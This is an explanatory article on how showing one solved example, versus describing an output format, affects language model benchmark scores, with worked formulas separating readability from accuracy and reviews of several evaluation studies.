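# Showing one example instead of describing the output format: what it does to language model evaluations

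## What it means to show a format with one example

One-shot prompting means putting one solved example in a language model's prompt, before the question it has to answer. A language model is a program that continues text, and the prompt is the text it is given. Evaluators compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They often use one-shot prompting when an answer must follow an exact syntax, such as that of a code patch, a formal plan or a graph of a sentence's meaning. Describing such a syntax can take pages, while a finished answer may fit in a few lines.

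### From prompt to score

Imagine a benchmark that tests whether a model can pull events out of plain sentences. For every sentence, human annotators have written a record with four fields: what happened, who took part, when, and where. For "Ana met Ben on 3 May" they wrote

```
meet | Ana, Ben | 3 May | -
```

with a hyphen at the end because the sentence names no place. This is a small case of a structured task, meaning a task whose answer must follow a fixed syntax that a program can read.

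The model now has to produce a record for a new sentence, "Carla phoned Dev on 9 June". The evaluator can describe the record:

```
Write the event in the sentence as a record with four fields:
the event, the participants, the date and the place.
Separate the fields with vertical bars. Leave a missing field empty.
```

Sentence: Carla phoned Dev on 9 June.
Record:
```

Or the evaluator can show one:

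```
Write the event in the sentence as a record.

Sentence: Ana met Ben on 3 May.
Record: meet | Ana, Ben | 3 May | -

Sentence: Carla phoned Dev on 9 June.
Record:
```

The longer description is a format instruction, which explains in words how to write the answer. The sentence about Ana and Ben and its record together form an example, meaning an input paired with its correct output.

Whatever the model writes next is its output. An answer extractor, usually a short program, looks for the answer in that output and passes it to the scorer, which compares it with the annotators' record. Suppose this extractor wants a line that splits at its vertical bars into exactly four pieces, and the scorer gives a point for an exact match. After reading the format instruction, a model could easily write this:

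```
| phone | Carla, Dev | 9 June | |
```

Every fact in the output is correct, and the format fits a fair reading of the instruction, since bars separate the fields and the missing field is empty. But the model wrote a table row with bars at both ends, so the line splits into six pieces, the extractor finds no answer, and the item scores zero.

An output is readable if the extractor finds an answer in it, and the readable rate is the share of such outputs. A readable output can still be marked wrong. The line `phone | Carla, Dev | June 9 | none` splits into four pieces but fails the exact match, although few people would call it wrong. Content accuracy, the share of answers that are right in substance whatever their form, would count this one as correct.

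Real benchmarks can be just as sensitive to this step as the strict, invented one. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, describes the same chain with an added step between extractor and scorer that tidies the answer, so that "$18" and "18.0" can both count as 18. To isolate the extractor, Verma ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,319 school mathematics problems with single-number answers, then scored the same stored outputs using three extraction rules. The scores differed by nearly 36 points. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37% correct. Taking only a number that followed a fixed marker gave 87.87%, because some responses put their final value elsewhere. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for a closing equals sign, gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a sum from the middle of the working.

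### An example in the prompt is not training

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave these set-ups the names that evaluators still use. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a few-shot prompt contains several (typically 10 to 100 in their experiments). The names refer only to the number of examples, so a zero-shot prompt may still include a page of instructions. A one-shot prompt, as Brown and colleagues defined it, includes a task description as well as the example. A comparison of zero-shot and one-shot results is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the instructions explained in each.

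The examples normally come from the benchmark's training split, which its makers keep separate from the test items and set aside for training models or choosing examples. Here, the Ana and Ben records are in the training split, and the Carla and Dev records are in the test split. An evaluator who used the Carla record as the example would give the model the answer to a test item. Brown and colleagues drew new examples at random from the training set for each test item, and used other data for the few tasks that had no training set.

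A one-shot prompt does not train the model, even if its example comes from the training split. Training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it continues any text, and the changes persist. Fine-tuning, which is further training on one task, typically takes thousands of solved examples or more. An example in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged and has no effect on later prompts that omit it. It works because a model that predicts likely continuations tends to follow a record with another in the same format.

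### Formats that resist description

Some formats hardly need an example. "Answer with one letter, A, B, C or D" covers nearly everything a multiple-choice test requires. Even then, a strict extractor can cause trouble. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) describes one that accepts only the exact form "Answer: A" and so may reject clear answers that are worded slightly differently. This is easy to fix because, with so few possible answers, an extractor can accept small variations with little risk of misreading one. The study's main results come from a tolerant extractor.

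An ordered list is already harder. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad. Their prompt gave no example and asked for either a list in JSON, a common notation for structured data, or one answer per line without numbering. The scorer compared answers by position, so one missing line could make every answer below it count as wrong. Several of the strongest models still added item labels or otherwise strayed from the layout. When Sánchez and colleagues rescored the same outputs with a more forgiving extractor, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 61.0 to 75.1 out of 100, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 52.2. Opus's lead grew from about 9 points to about 23, on a test of only 14 tasks.

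The Ana and Ben record follows many formatting rules without stating them. The verb is in lower case and in its base form, "meet" and not "met". A bar with a space on each side separates the fields, and the line has no bar at either end and no full stop. A comma separates the participants, never "and". The day comes before the month, the month is a word, and there is no year. A hyphen marks a missing field. Each of these rules is easy to put in a sentence, but someone has to notice all of them, and a person who has looked at several hundred records has probably stopped seeing half.

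Symbols make it worse when people lack a common name for them. One reader's "vertical bar" is another's "pipe", and an instruction to "use a dash" could produce the long dash of printed books, which doesn't match a hyphen. Then there is nesting. Suppose the sentence is "Ana told Carla that she had met Ben on 3 May", and the annotators put one record inside another:

```
tell | Ana, Carla, [meet | Ana, Ben | 3 May | -] | - | -
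```

A participant may itself be a record. In that case, it goes in square brackets and keeps its own bars, which do not count towards the four fields of the outer record. Most people would rather see an example line than read this description, even though the description is accurate.

The conventions that determine what belongs in the record are the hardest to describe. Pang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline Learning for In-Context Information Extraction*, point out that the annotators' guidelines for one well-known relation extraction task run to more than 33 pages. They also give an example from another benchmark, where the task is to label how two things in a sentence are related. In "The shipments have arrived into the stock", the stock could be either the shipments' container or their destination. Under the benchmark's guidelines, verbs of motion take precedence over static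 relations, so the stock is the destination. A model that hasn't been given this rule can't infer it from the names of the two relations.

Written guidelines have gaps, so people who have the full rules need worked examples too. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, note that new human annotators usually train by labeling a few documents and comparing the result with finished annotations. The annotator's understanding is then corrected, or the guideline is rewritten.

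Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, give a rough measure of how much unwritten rules matter. They took 24 published papers, most of which had trained a model for a particular labelling or ranking task, and replaced those models with Jev, an off-the-shelf model that returns a probability for each option in a question. Jev did worse than the published method on 34 of 46 test sets, and they attribute 18 of those shortfalls mainly to a convention that the label's name leaves out. In one set of social media posts, for example, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. They gave the label to 150 posts, while Jev, which took the words literally, gave it to 85. These shortfalls can't be due to output syntax, because Jev only chooses among the options it is given.

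The count of 18 is a judgment, based on diagnoses that a language model drafted and one author checked. In a follow-up test, Šuppa and Kopčan added sentences stating the conventions to the prompt, and scores rose by only 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 points for questions they had optimised on labelled data. Conventions may explain less than the diagnoses suggest, or a sentence may be a poor way to convey them.

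One example would not necessarily do better. The Ana and Ben record shows every punctuation rule at once, which is its main advantage over the description, but it shows a rule about content only if the sentence happens to involve one. It doesn't show what the last field is for, since that field holds a hyphen. Given "Carla visited Dev in Oslo", a model that had seen only this example would have to guess where Oslo goes.

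### Where the practice came from

The practice is slightly older than its name. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) put sample questions and answers in the prompt of a trivia test to help the model "infer the short answer style of the dataset". The test counted only exact matches, so a correct answer inside a longer sentence would have been marked wrong. With these examples in the prompt, GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the questions correctly.

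A year later Brown and colleagues tested its much larger successor, GPT-3, and treated one-shot as a separate category because it matches how people often give each other tasks. Someone who hires workers on a crowdsourcing site commonly includes one demonstration, and the content or format of a task can be hard to convey without any examples. Brown and colleagues called some zero-shot tests "unfairly hard". They gave the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, which doesn't specify what the table should include or how to lay it out, so even a person who knew every record could produce the wrong table.

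Brown and colleagues' own results show that one example may be too few. In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage, and models tend to lose points by writing a word that continues the passage sensibly but doesn't end the sentence. The researchers rewrote the items as fill-in-the-blank questions and put solved ones first, so that GPT-3 could infer that the answer was exactly one word. GPT-3 scored 86.4% with several examples but 72.5% with one, which was below its 76.2% on the plain passages with no examples. The researchers suspected that the models needed several examples to recognise the pattern.

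Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, recommended examples for tasks that require "a bespoke format", which seems to cover the event record. But most of their paper argues that examples often teach GPT-3 nothing and only help it locate a task it has already learned. They tested this on French-to-English translation, scored by overlap with a human translation. On the larger of two GPT-3 models, a prompt in the style of the original GPT-3 paper scored 18.7 without examples and 24.1 with one, as if the model had learned from the example. A simpler prompt, with just the words "French:" and "English:" and the phrase to translate, scored 33.3 without an example and 27.6 with one. When they inspected the outputs, they found that the model had treated the example as part of a continuing story, so its subject matter leaked into the translation. The test covered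 only one language pair and two models, but it shows how a gain from an example can depend on starting with a poor prompt.

All of this concerned models from 2019 to 2021, which had learned to continue text but had no special training in following instructions. Current models need less help. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, still ranks examples among the most reliable ways to steer output format. But for formats such as JSON, it advises developers to try simply asking first, because newer models can reliably match complex schemas (formal lists of the fields an answer must have) when told to. This weakens the 2020 argument where a full schema exists, but does little to weaken it for unwritten conventions.

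Evaluators also use examples that show much more than a format. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025) pairs each test problem in a mathematics benchmark with a training problem of similar type and difficulty, and includes the training problem's complete step-by-step solution. A model could copy the layout or the method of that solution.

The GPT-3 results had the same ambiguity. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly with no example and 25.3% with one. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions, the style of their answers, or both might be unlike GPT-3's training data. If the answer style was the obstacle, GPT-3 may have been able to answer many of the questions without the example, and the improvement was a format gain, which is the part of a score increase that comes from writing answers where the extractor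 looks rather than from better answers. If the questions were the obstacle, the example helped GPT-3 find answers it would otherwise have missed. An evaluator can't tell from the two percentages which explanation is right.

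## What a score measures when format and ability are mixed

Each of GPT-3's two WebQuestions scores may combine how often the extractor found an answer with how often the answers it found were right. An evaluator who records these rates separately can say much more about the effect of an example.

### A score is a product

Let r be the readable rate, and let a be the accuracy among readable outputs, meaning the share of them that the scorer marks correct. Unreadable outputs earn nothing, so the score S is

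```
S = r × a
```

Two hypothetical models are tested on the event-record benchmark with a format instruction and no example. Model A writes a readable record half the time, and 80% of its readable records are correct, so it scores 0.50 × 0.80 = 40%. Model B writes a readable record 95% of the time, but only 60% of those are correct, so it scores 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% and looks clearly better.

Suppose the evaluator now adds the Ana and Ben example, which raises r to 0.98 for A and 0.97 for B and leaves a unchanged. A then scores 78% and B scores 58%. The ranking reverses because A has stopped putting bars at the ends of its lines, although neither model has become better at finding events in sentences.

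The readable rate depends on the extractor as much as on the model. In one condition of *More Than Just Style* (2026), a study of personality in language models, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 1,009 inputs under an instruction to write only a single label. It followed the instruction 77 times and added an explanation after the label the other 932 times. The study's extractor takes the leading label, so it could read all 1,009 outputs. An extractor that accepted only a bare label would have given a readable rate of 7.6%.

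### What the unreadable outputs may contain

The score treats every unreadable output as a wrong answer. If a fraction u of them are right in substance, then

```
content accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × u
```

The evaluator usually doesn't know u, but u is between 0 and 1, so content accuracy is between S and S + (1 − r).

| Model | Prompt | r | a | Score | Possible content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
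| A | no example | 0.50 | 0.80 | 40% | 40% to 90% |
| B | no example | 0.95 | 0.60 | 57% | 57% to 62% |
| A | one example | 0.98 | 0.80 | 78% | 78% to 80% |
| B | one example | 0.97 | 0.60 | 58% | 58% to 61% |

Without the example, A's range contains B's, so we can't tell which model reads sentences better. With the example, the ranges no longer overlap, so A is ahead whatever the remaining unreadable outputs contain. This is perhaps the best reason to show an example. But each range applies only to the answers its prompt produced, and an example may change the answers as well as their format.

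Real models come close to both extremes of u. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 open models on 15 tests and told them to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. A separate language model then judged whether each answer was correct, regardless of format, and it agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of a sample of 3,212. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the extractor couldn't read 92.1% of Llama-3 70B's outputs. This lowered the model's score by 71.5 points, so about 78% of the unreadable outputs were right. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, half of Apertus 8B's outputs were unreadable and none of those were right. The readable rate alone would not have shown whether a model could solve the problems.

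The bounds also assume that the scorer judges readable answers correctly. On four reading-comprehension tests, the extractor could read nearly everything Gemma-3 27B wrote, yet the score was 28.7 points too low. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues explain that such models often gave wordy answers that followed the format but failed the comparison with the reference text.

### Dividing by the readable rate

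Since S = r × a, dividing the score by r gives a, which looks like a score with the formatting problem removed. In *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) use this correction. They tested four models on eight tasks in 15 formats, such as bold type, bullet points and JSON. Their "systematic" score is S, and their "true" score is content accuracy, which only a perfect extractor could measure. They estimate the true score by dividing S by the share of outputs that followed the format.

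The correction treats the readable outputs as a random sample of all outputs, and often they aren't. In the experiments of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the extractor failed on 0.6% of Qwen-3 32B's outputs for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but on 6.3% for MATH and 50% for the 2024 AIME. This may be partly because they capped outputs at 2,048 tokens (word pieces), and a model that is still working at the cap never writes its final line.

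An invented example shows how far off the estimate can be. Suppose half the sentences in the event benchmark are easy and half are hard. A model gets 90% of the easy sentences and 30% of the hard ones right, so its content accuracy is 60%. Its records are also readable for 90% of the easy sentences and 30% of the hard ones, perhaps because hard sentences need nested records. If right and wrong answers are equally readable within each group, the readable rate r is 0.60, the score S is 45%, and the estimate a = S/r is 75%. The estimate is 15 points too high because three quarters of the readable records come from easy sentences.

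Do and colleagues do set a minimum readable rate, below which they distrust the estimate. For a test of n items it is

```
r ≥ 1 / (1 + n × (ε / (t × s))²)
```

where ε is the error they tolerate (5 points), s is the standard deviation of the scores on readable items, and t is a constant of about 2 that corresponds to 95% confidence. For a model that gets half its readable answers right, a test of 200 items requires r to be about 0.66. With 10,000 items, about 0.04 is enough. But this rule deals only with chance error, which shrinks as a test grows. If hard items drop out more often than easy ones, they do so in a large test as well.

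The estimates can be strange when r is tiny. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Do and colleagues report an estimated accuracy of 100% for Mistral 7B when it had to put its answer in triple quotation marks, even though the readable rate was 0.03%. They warn that a high estimate is reliable only if enough outputs follow the format.

One measure of format bias is the variance of a model's estimated scores across formats. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, with seven ways of marking the final answer, the variance was 235, or a standard deviation of about 15 points. Adding one example lowered the variance and raised the average share of readable answers from 73% to 79%, while five examples raised that share to 85%. Fine-tuning on 6,500 formatted answers cut the variance to 0.71.

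This measure has the same weakness as the estimates it uses. Mistral's estimated accuracy on multiple-choice questions averaged 58.69% when it answered with a letter and 4.22% when it had to write out the option. This gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the 4.22% averages four results that each had a readable rate below 2.3%. In one of them no output was readable, and Do and colleagues entered the unknown accuracy as zero.

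Used carefully, a score on valid outputs alone can still show things about ability that a score mixing format and ability can't. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tests whether models consistently apply the rules for judging bias in medical research. Its evaluation program retries any output that isn't valid JSON with permitted answer codes, and the reported results cover only valid outputs. Llama 3.3 70B produced 626 valid outputs, and none of them was fully consistent on one measure, so formatting can't explain that zero. Comparing models is riskier because they may be scored on different cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 554 valid outputs, and the missing ones may have been harder cases.

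### Splitting a change in score

The same formula can divide a score increase between r and a. Let r0 and a0 be the values without the example, and r1 and a1 the values with it. The total change is r1a1 − r0a0. Changing r first and then a gives

```
(r1 − r0) × a0  +  (a1 − a0) × r1
```

and changing a first gives

```
(r1 − r0) × a1  +  (a1 − a0) × r0
```

Both expressions add up exactly to the total. There is no good reason to prefer either order, so the usual compromise is to average them:

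```
format part  = (r1 − r0) × (a0 + a1) / 2
content part = (a1 − a0) × (r0 + r1) / 2
```

Suppose an example raises r from 0.50 to 0.98 and a from 0.80 to 0.82. The score rises 40.4 points, from 40.0% to 80.4%. The format part of that increase is 0.48 × 0.81, or 38.9 points, and the content part is 0.02 × 0.74, or 1.5 points. A reader who saw only the two scores might conclude that the example doubled the model's ability.

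A split this lopsided occurs in one task of *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text. The task's output is a JSON description of a scene. A repair to how the test generated and routed outputs, with no example involved, raised the share of Gemini 3 Flash's outputs that parsed from 20.8% to 99.3%. Its mean score rose from 16.8% to 78.8%. Dividing each score by its readable rate gives an *a* of about 0.81 before the repair and 0.79 after it. The format part is therefore 62.8 points and the content part is −0.8, so the original score mostly measured how the test generated and routed outputs.

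However, this split doesn't prove what caused a change in the score. In the earlier case of a model with easy and hard sentences, if an example makes every record readable without changing any answers, the score rises from 45% to 60%, and all 15 points come from better formatting. But *a*, the accuracy on readable records, falls from 0.75 to 0.60 because the hard sentences now count in full. The formulas therefore give a format part of +27 points and a content part of −12, which wrongly suggests that the example made the model worse at the task.

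The error can also go the other way. An example that shows a useful method may raise both rates, and part of the rise in r may come from the model finishing problems where it used to lose track. Checking this requires judging the content of the unreadable outputs too. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports such a measure and finds that a method that forces valid syntax raised valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while content accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

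### One example fits more than one rule

So far, the example has only had to specify punctuation. It must also convey rules, and there is a logical limit to how well one example can do that, however good the model is.

The record for "Ana met Ben on 3 May" lists the participants as "Ana, Ben", which is both alphabetical order and the order in which the sentence mentions them. For "Dev phoned Carla on 9 June", alphabetical order gives "Carla, Dev" and order of mention gives "Dev, Carla". The model can't determine from the example which rule the annotators followed. If they sorted alphabetically, an exact-match scorer will reject "Dev, Carla". That output is readable, so the rejection lowers a and not r, and it looks like a failure to understand the sentence.

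The instruction "List the participants in alphabetical order" tells the model which order to use. An example that pairs "Zoe met Ben" with the record "Ben, Zoe" would also help, because it rules out order of mention, though it still fits a rule that puts the person acted upon first. But an evaluator who picks that example on purpose has already noticed the ambiguity and could have written the instruction instead. If half the sentences in the training split name people out of alphabetical order, a random example fails to distinguish alphabetical order from order of mention half the time, and five random examples fail about one time in 32.

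When several rules fit the example, which one the model follows depends on its inductive biases, or tendencies to favor some rules over others. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) studies this situation.

A written description of the output format can leave details unspecified. For example, "alphabetical order" doesn't specify whether to sort people by first name or surname, or whether "the committee" belongs under T or C.

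A model can also misread an instruction that seems clear to the person who wrote it. Do and colleagues found that models told to put the final answer in quotation marks often quoted parts of the surrounding text too. When they asked Gemma 7B for a Python list, it often wrote a program instead. An example list in the prompt would probably have prevented that.

### What the test is a test of

Whether a format failure makes a score wrong depends on what the score is for. Psychologists call this problem construct validity. A construct is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score is evidence for claims about the ability it targets.

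Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what establishes construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the main accounts. The nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, defines a construct by its expected relations to other constructs and to observable results. Researchers check validity by testing whether scores show the expected correlations. For instance, models that are good at event extraction should also be good at other kinds of reading comprehension. If scores on the event benchmark correlated more strongly with scores on a JSON-writing test than with scores on reading tests across many models, the benchmark would be largely a format test.

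Under the inferential account, from Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane, we judge whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. Model A's 40% and model B's 57% are good evidence that B will deliver more usable records to a program that uses this prompt and extractor, but poor evidence that B understands events better, since A's content accuracy could be anywhere up to 90%.

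Freiesleben prefers the nomological account because the inferential one gives little help in deciding what a word like "reasoning" means. That objection is fair for reasoning but weaker for output format, where people mostly agree on what the two abilities are and disagree about which claim the score should support.

The nomological check is also harder to run than it sounds, because a correlation between a reading test and a JSON test may show only that bigger models do better at both. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large set of public benchmark results and found that the common factors researchers extract from such scores are often proxies for model size.

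### Is format part of the ability?

Some benchmark makers count format failures on purpose. In *LDU-Bench*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test models on microscope images of defects in computer chips. They give zero for invalid JSON, a label outside the permitted list or a missing coordinate, and they don't repair answers by hand. They argue that whether a review pipeline can use a model depends partly on the model's ability to follow the format. The argument is stronger for code patches, since a patch can't fix anything if a program can't apply it.

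The decision hardly matters in LDU-Bench, because r is so close to 1 that S and a are nearly equal. Across six models, 99.88% of outputs were valid, and even the weakest model, Gemma 4 31B, omitted only 33 of 984 locations.

The deployment argument also depends on the deployed system using the same prompt and extractor as the test. A company that found half of model A's records unreadable would probably add an example or loosen its extractor quickly. The zero-shot readable rate is a better guide when nobody can make these fixes in advance, such as when users write their own prompts.

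Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability but argue that it shouldn't distort scores for knowledge or mathematics. Bean and colleagues similarly advise benchmark makers to test formatting skill separately and allow retries.

The fullest theoretical account of this problem comes from child psychology. A child who has the ability under study may still fail a test because the question is confusing or requires too much memory. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. Infants of six to nine months, for instance, look towards objects that someone names, long before they can say the names. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply the idea to language models. They distinguish a test with fewer demands from an easier test. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas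 turning the sums into word problems adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic.

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on four tasks, each in a more demanding and a less demanding form. In two tasks, the model had to write its answer in the more demanding form, but only had to give the right option a higher probability than the alternatives in the less demanding one. In the other two, the model had to answer a question about language in the more demanding form, while in the less demanding one the researchers measured the probabilities it gave to words and sentences. Models generally did better on the less demanding form. The gap tended to be smaller in larger models, and this relation was statistically significant in three of the four tasks. The gap also shrank during training in both tasks where Hu and Frank examined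 it.

If output format works the same way, a strict format would understate weak models' ability most, and an example would help them most. But none of these experiments varied the syntax of an answer, so applying their results to format is only an analogy. A stronger model can also have more trouble with format than a weaker one. On MATH, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found 92.1% of Llama-3 70B's outputs unreadable but only 18.5% of Llama-3 8B's.

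*FoFo* (Xia, Xing and colleagues, 2024) treats format-following as a separate ability. Its benchmark has 494 instructions, averaging about 2,900 characters each, that ask for documents in 248 formats from fields such as medicine, law and manufacturing. GPT-4 judges whether each response meets every format requirement, and a response that misses any of them fails.

Xia and colleagues compared models' FoFo scores with their scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two benchmarks that judge content. Openchat V3.2-super and WizardLM 13B V1.2 were almost level on both, at about 89% on AlpacaEval and 7.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench. On FoFo, Openchat scored 31.22% and WizardLM scored 63.54%. The researchers concluded that format-following is independent of the ability to produce good content.

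The pair shows that the two abilities don't always go together, but calling them "independent" overstates it. Eleven of the models have scores on both FoFo and MT-Bench, and the rank correlation between the two sets is about 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GPT-4 came first on both and GPT-3.5 second. By Kearns's reasoning, some of that agreement may reflect model size or general quality. All the models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the scores themselves are a poor guide to current models.

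GPT-4 was also a lenient judge. Human experts checked 100 of its verdicts on one model and disagreed with 16, and in all 16 it had missed a fault. Some of the faults it looks for are hard to call formatting. One FoFo task asks for a medical prescription with at least three lifestyle recommendations that suit the diagnosis, so a response with only two fails on format, although a doctor would probably say it left out advice.

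## Experiments that compare one example with written instructions

An evaluator can measure what an example adds by running the same questions with and without it while keeping the instruction fixed. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) did this in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* while checking another team's results. They ran six prompts on six open models, using 10,000 mathematics questions, about half from GSM8K and half from MATH. They limited replies to 50 tokens and extracted the answer from inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that mathematics benchmarks often use to mark a final answer.

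### The example "What is 1+1?"

The other team's prompt included an instruction to give only the final answer, "formatted strictly as \boxed{ANSWER}". For the one-shot version, Westerhoff and colleagues put a solved example before the real question. The example had the same instruction and layout, with the question "What is 1+1?" and the answer `\boxed{2}`.

Using 1+1 as the example makes the results much easier to interpret, because it can't help a model with competition algebra the way a solved problem from the training split might. Accuracy still rose from 0.1% to 22.6% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.5% to 34.8% for Qwen3-32B, from 22.7% to 37.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 22.1% to 33.7% for Qwen3-8B. LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 19.4% without the example and 19.2% with it.

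Two failures caused the low scores without the example. Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder, writing `\boxed{ANSWER}` instead of a number, in 43.8% of its outputs. With the example, it almost never did this. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-32B started working through the question, although the prompt asked only for the answer, and ran out of tokens before they reached the box. This happened in 99.5% and 98.2% of their outputs without the example, and in 1.0% and 38.6% with it. Each failure occurred in at most about 2.5% of LLaMA-3.2-3B's outputs, so the example had little to correct.

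The placeholder is partly an example, since it shows the box with a dummy word inside. Removing that word from the instruction might have been enough to prevent the copying, but we don't know, because none of the six prompts changed only the placeholder.

Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, the sixth model, doesn't fit this account. About 97% of its outputs contained a usable answer without the example and 98% with it, yet its score rose from 16.3% to 19.3%. On 10,000 questions, that difference is far too large to be chance. If we split the increase with the formula for *r* and *a*, format accounts for only about 0.2 points and content for 2.8. The one-shot prompt contains the instruction twice, so repetition may have helped. The example may also have led the model to write the boxed answer in a form that the scorer accepts more often. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

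### Readable answers can be worse answers

For Qwen3-8B, the split gives a format part of +16.2 points and a content part of −4.6 points. Without the example, 39.6% of its usable answers were correct. With it, nearly every answer was usable, but only 33.7% were correct. One possible reason is that, without the example, the model copied the placeholder mostly on hard questions, so those questions counted toward the percentage only once the example was added. The example may also have made some answers worse.

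Westerhoff and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on two more sets of arithmetic word problems, ASDiv and MAWPS, and tried raising the token limit from 50 to 512.

| Prompt and token limit | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| instruction only, 50 tokens | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| instruction and example, 50 tokens | 68.1% | 62.9% |
| instruction only, 512 tokens | 89.8% | 69.6% |

On ASDiv, the model scored almost 22 points higher when it ignored the request for a bare answer and had room to finish its working than when the example got it to answer at once. Under the 50-token limit, answering at once was the only way to score, so someone who saw only the first two rows would probably conclude that the example had brought out the model's full ability.

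The same limit affected Qwen3-32B even with the example. On test questions sorted into five levels of difficulty, 8% of its outputs had no box at the easiest level and 75% at the hardest. Dividing by the readable rate is unsafe when outputs are lost non-randomly like this.

### Is it the example or the instruction?

A score of 0.1% reflects the instruction used as much as the lack of an example. The sweep also included an instruction from a different research project, to put the final answer in a box and give no explanation, which had no placeholder for the model to copy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each instruction, with and without an example, and for a third method in which the researchers began the model's reply with the opening of the box and let the model continue.

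| Model | Placeholder instruction | Placeholder instruction and example | No-explanation instruction | No-explanation instruction and example | No-explanation instruction and started reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 16.3 | 19.3 | 2.0 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1 | 22.6 | 22.1 | 21.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 33.7 | 5.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
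| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 34.8 | 31.2 | 51.4 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 19.2 | 16.0 | 18.8 | 19.3 |

Changing the instruction raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0.1% to 22.1%, nearly as much as the example did. The same change lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 5.1%, because 91.2% of the outputs had no box.

These comparisons between instructions don't isolate the effect of wording. The no-explanation prompts also used a different scoring program and a chat template, which labels text as coming from the user or the model. When Westerhoff and colleagues added the template to the placeholder instruction and example on a sample of 200 questions, accuracy fell for all six models, including from 40% to 1% for Qwen3-32B. So we can't tell how much of Qwen3-8B's 5.1% is due to the wording.

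Each pair of columns with the same instruction is a fair test of the example. In the no-explanation pair, the wording, template and scorer stay the same. The example added nothing on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, where at most 2% of outputs lacked a box without it. It added about 25 points on Qwen3-8B and 20 on Qwen3-32B, where the losses had been large. This is the strongest evidence in the sweep that the example mostly repairs format, because its effect on the same model depends on whether the instruction alone had already worked.

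Starting the model's reply for it worked about as well as showing an example on most models, and every output then contained a box. Using both together never beat the better of the two. However, an evaluator can start the reply only if the model's interface allows it, and if the reply must begin with the answer, the model can't work through the problem first.

The position of an example also seems to matter. Qwen3-32B scored 1% with the chat template when the example was part of a single user message, and 51.4% when it appeared as an earlier question that the model had already answered. The wording and scorer also differed, and the first score comes from only 200 questions, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

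The example is useful for an evaluator who can't tune the prompt for each model. The placeholder instruction with an example scored best on four of the six models and was never significantly worse than the instruction alone. But the researchers chose it after a smaller pilot in which examples and started replies had worked best, whereas they used both instructions as they found them. A written instruction selected the same way might have done better.

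### A published gain that turned out to be formatting

Westerhoff and colleagues were checking *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), which studied a model's layers rather than its prompts. A language model normally passes text through its layers in a fixed order. Li, Li and Zhou trained a small network, the router, to choose a different path for each question by skipping some layers and running others twice. They reported higher accuracy on every model in their results. The natural interpretation was that some questions need more computation and that the router could identify them.

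Westerhoff and colleagues ran the released search code on four models, using the original prompt and a reconstruction of the original questions. They also applied one altered path to every question, a control that Li and colleagues had not used. The router clearly improved scores only on Qwen2.5-3B, by up to 13.5 points, and improved them slightly on Qwen3-8B, by up to 1.9. Those were the two models with severe format failures. Wherever the router improved scores, the single fixed path improved them more, and on the easiest questions it raised Qwen2.5-3B's score by 34 to 43 points.

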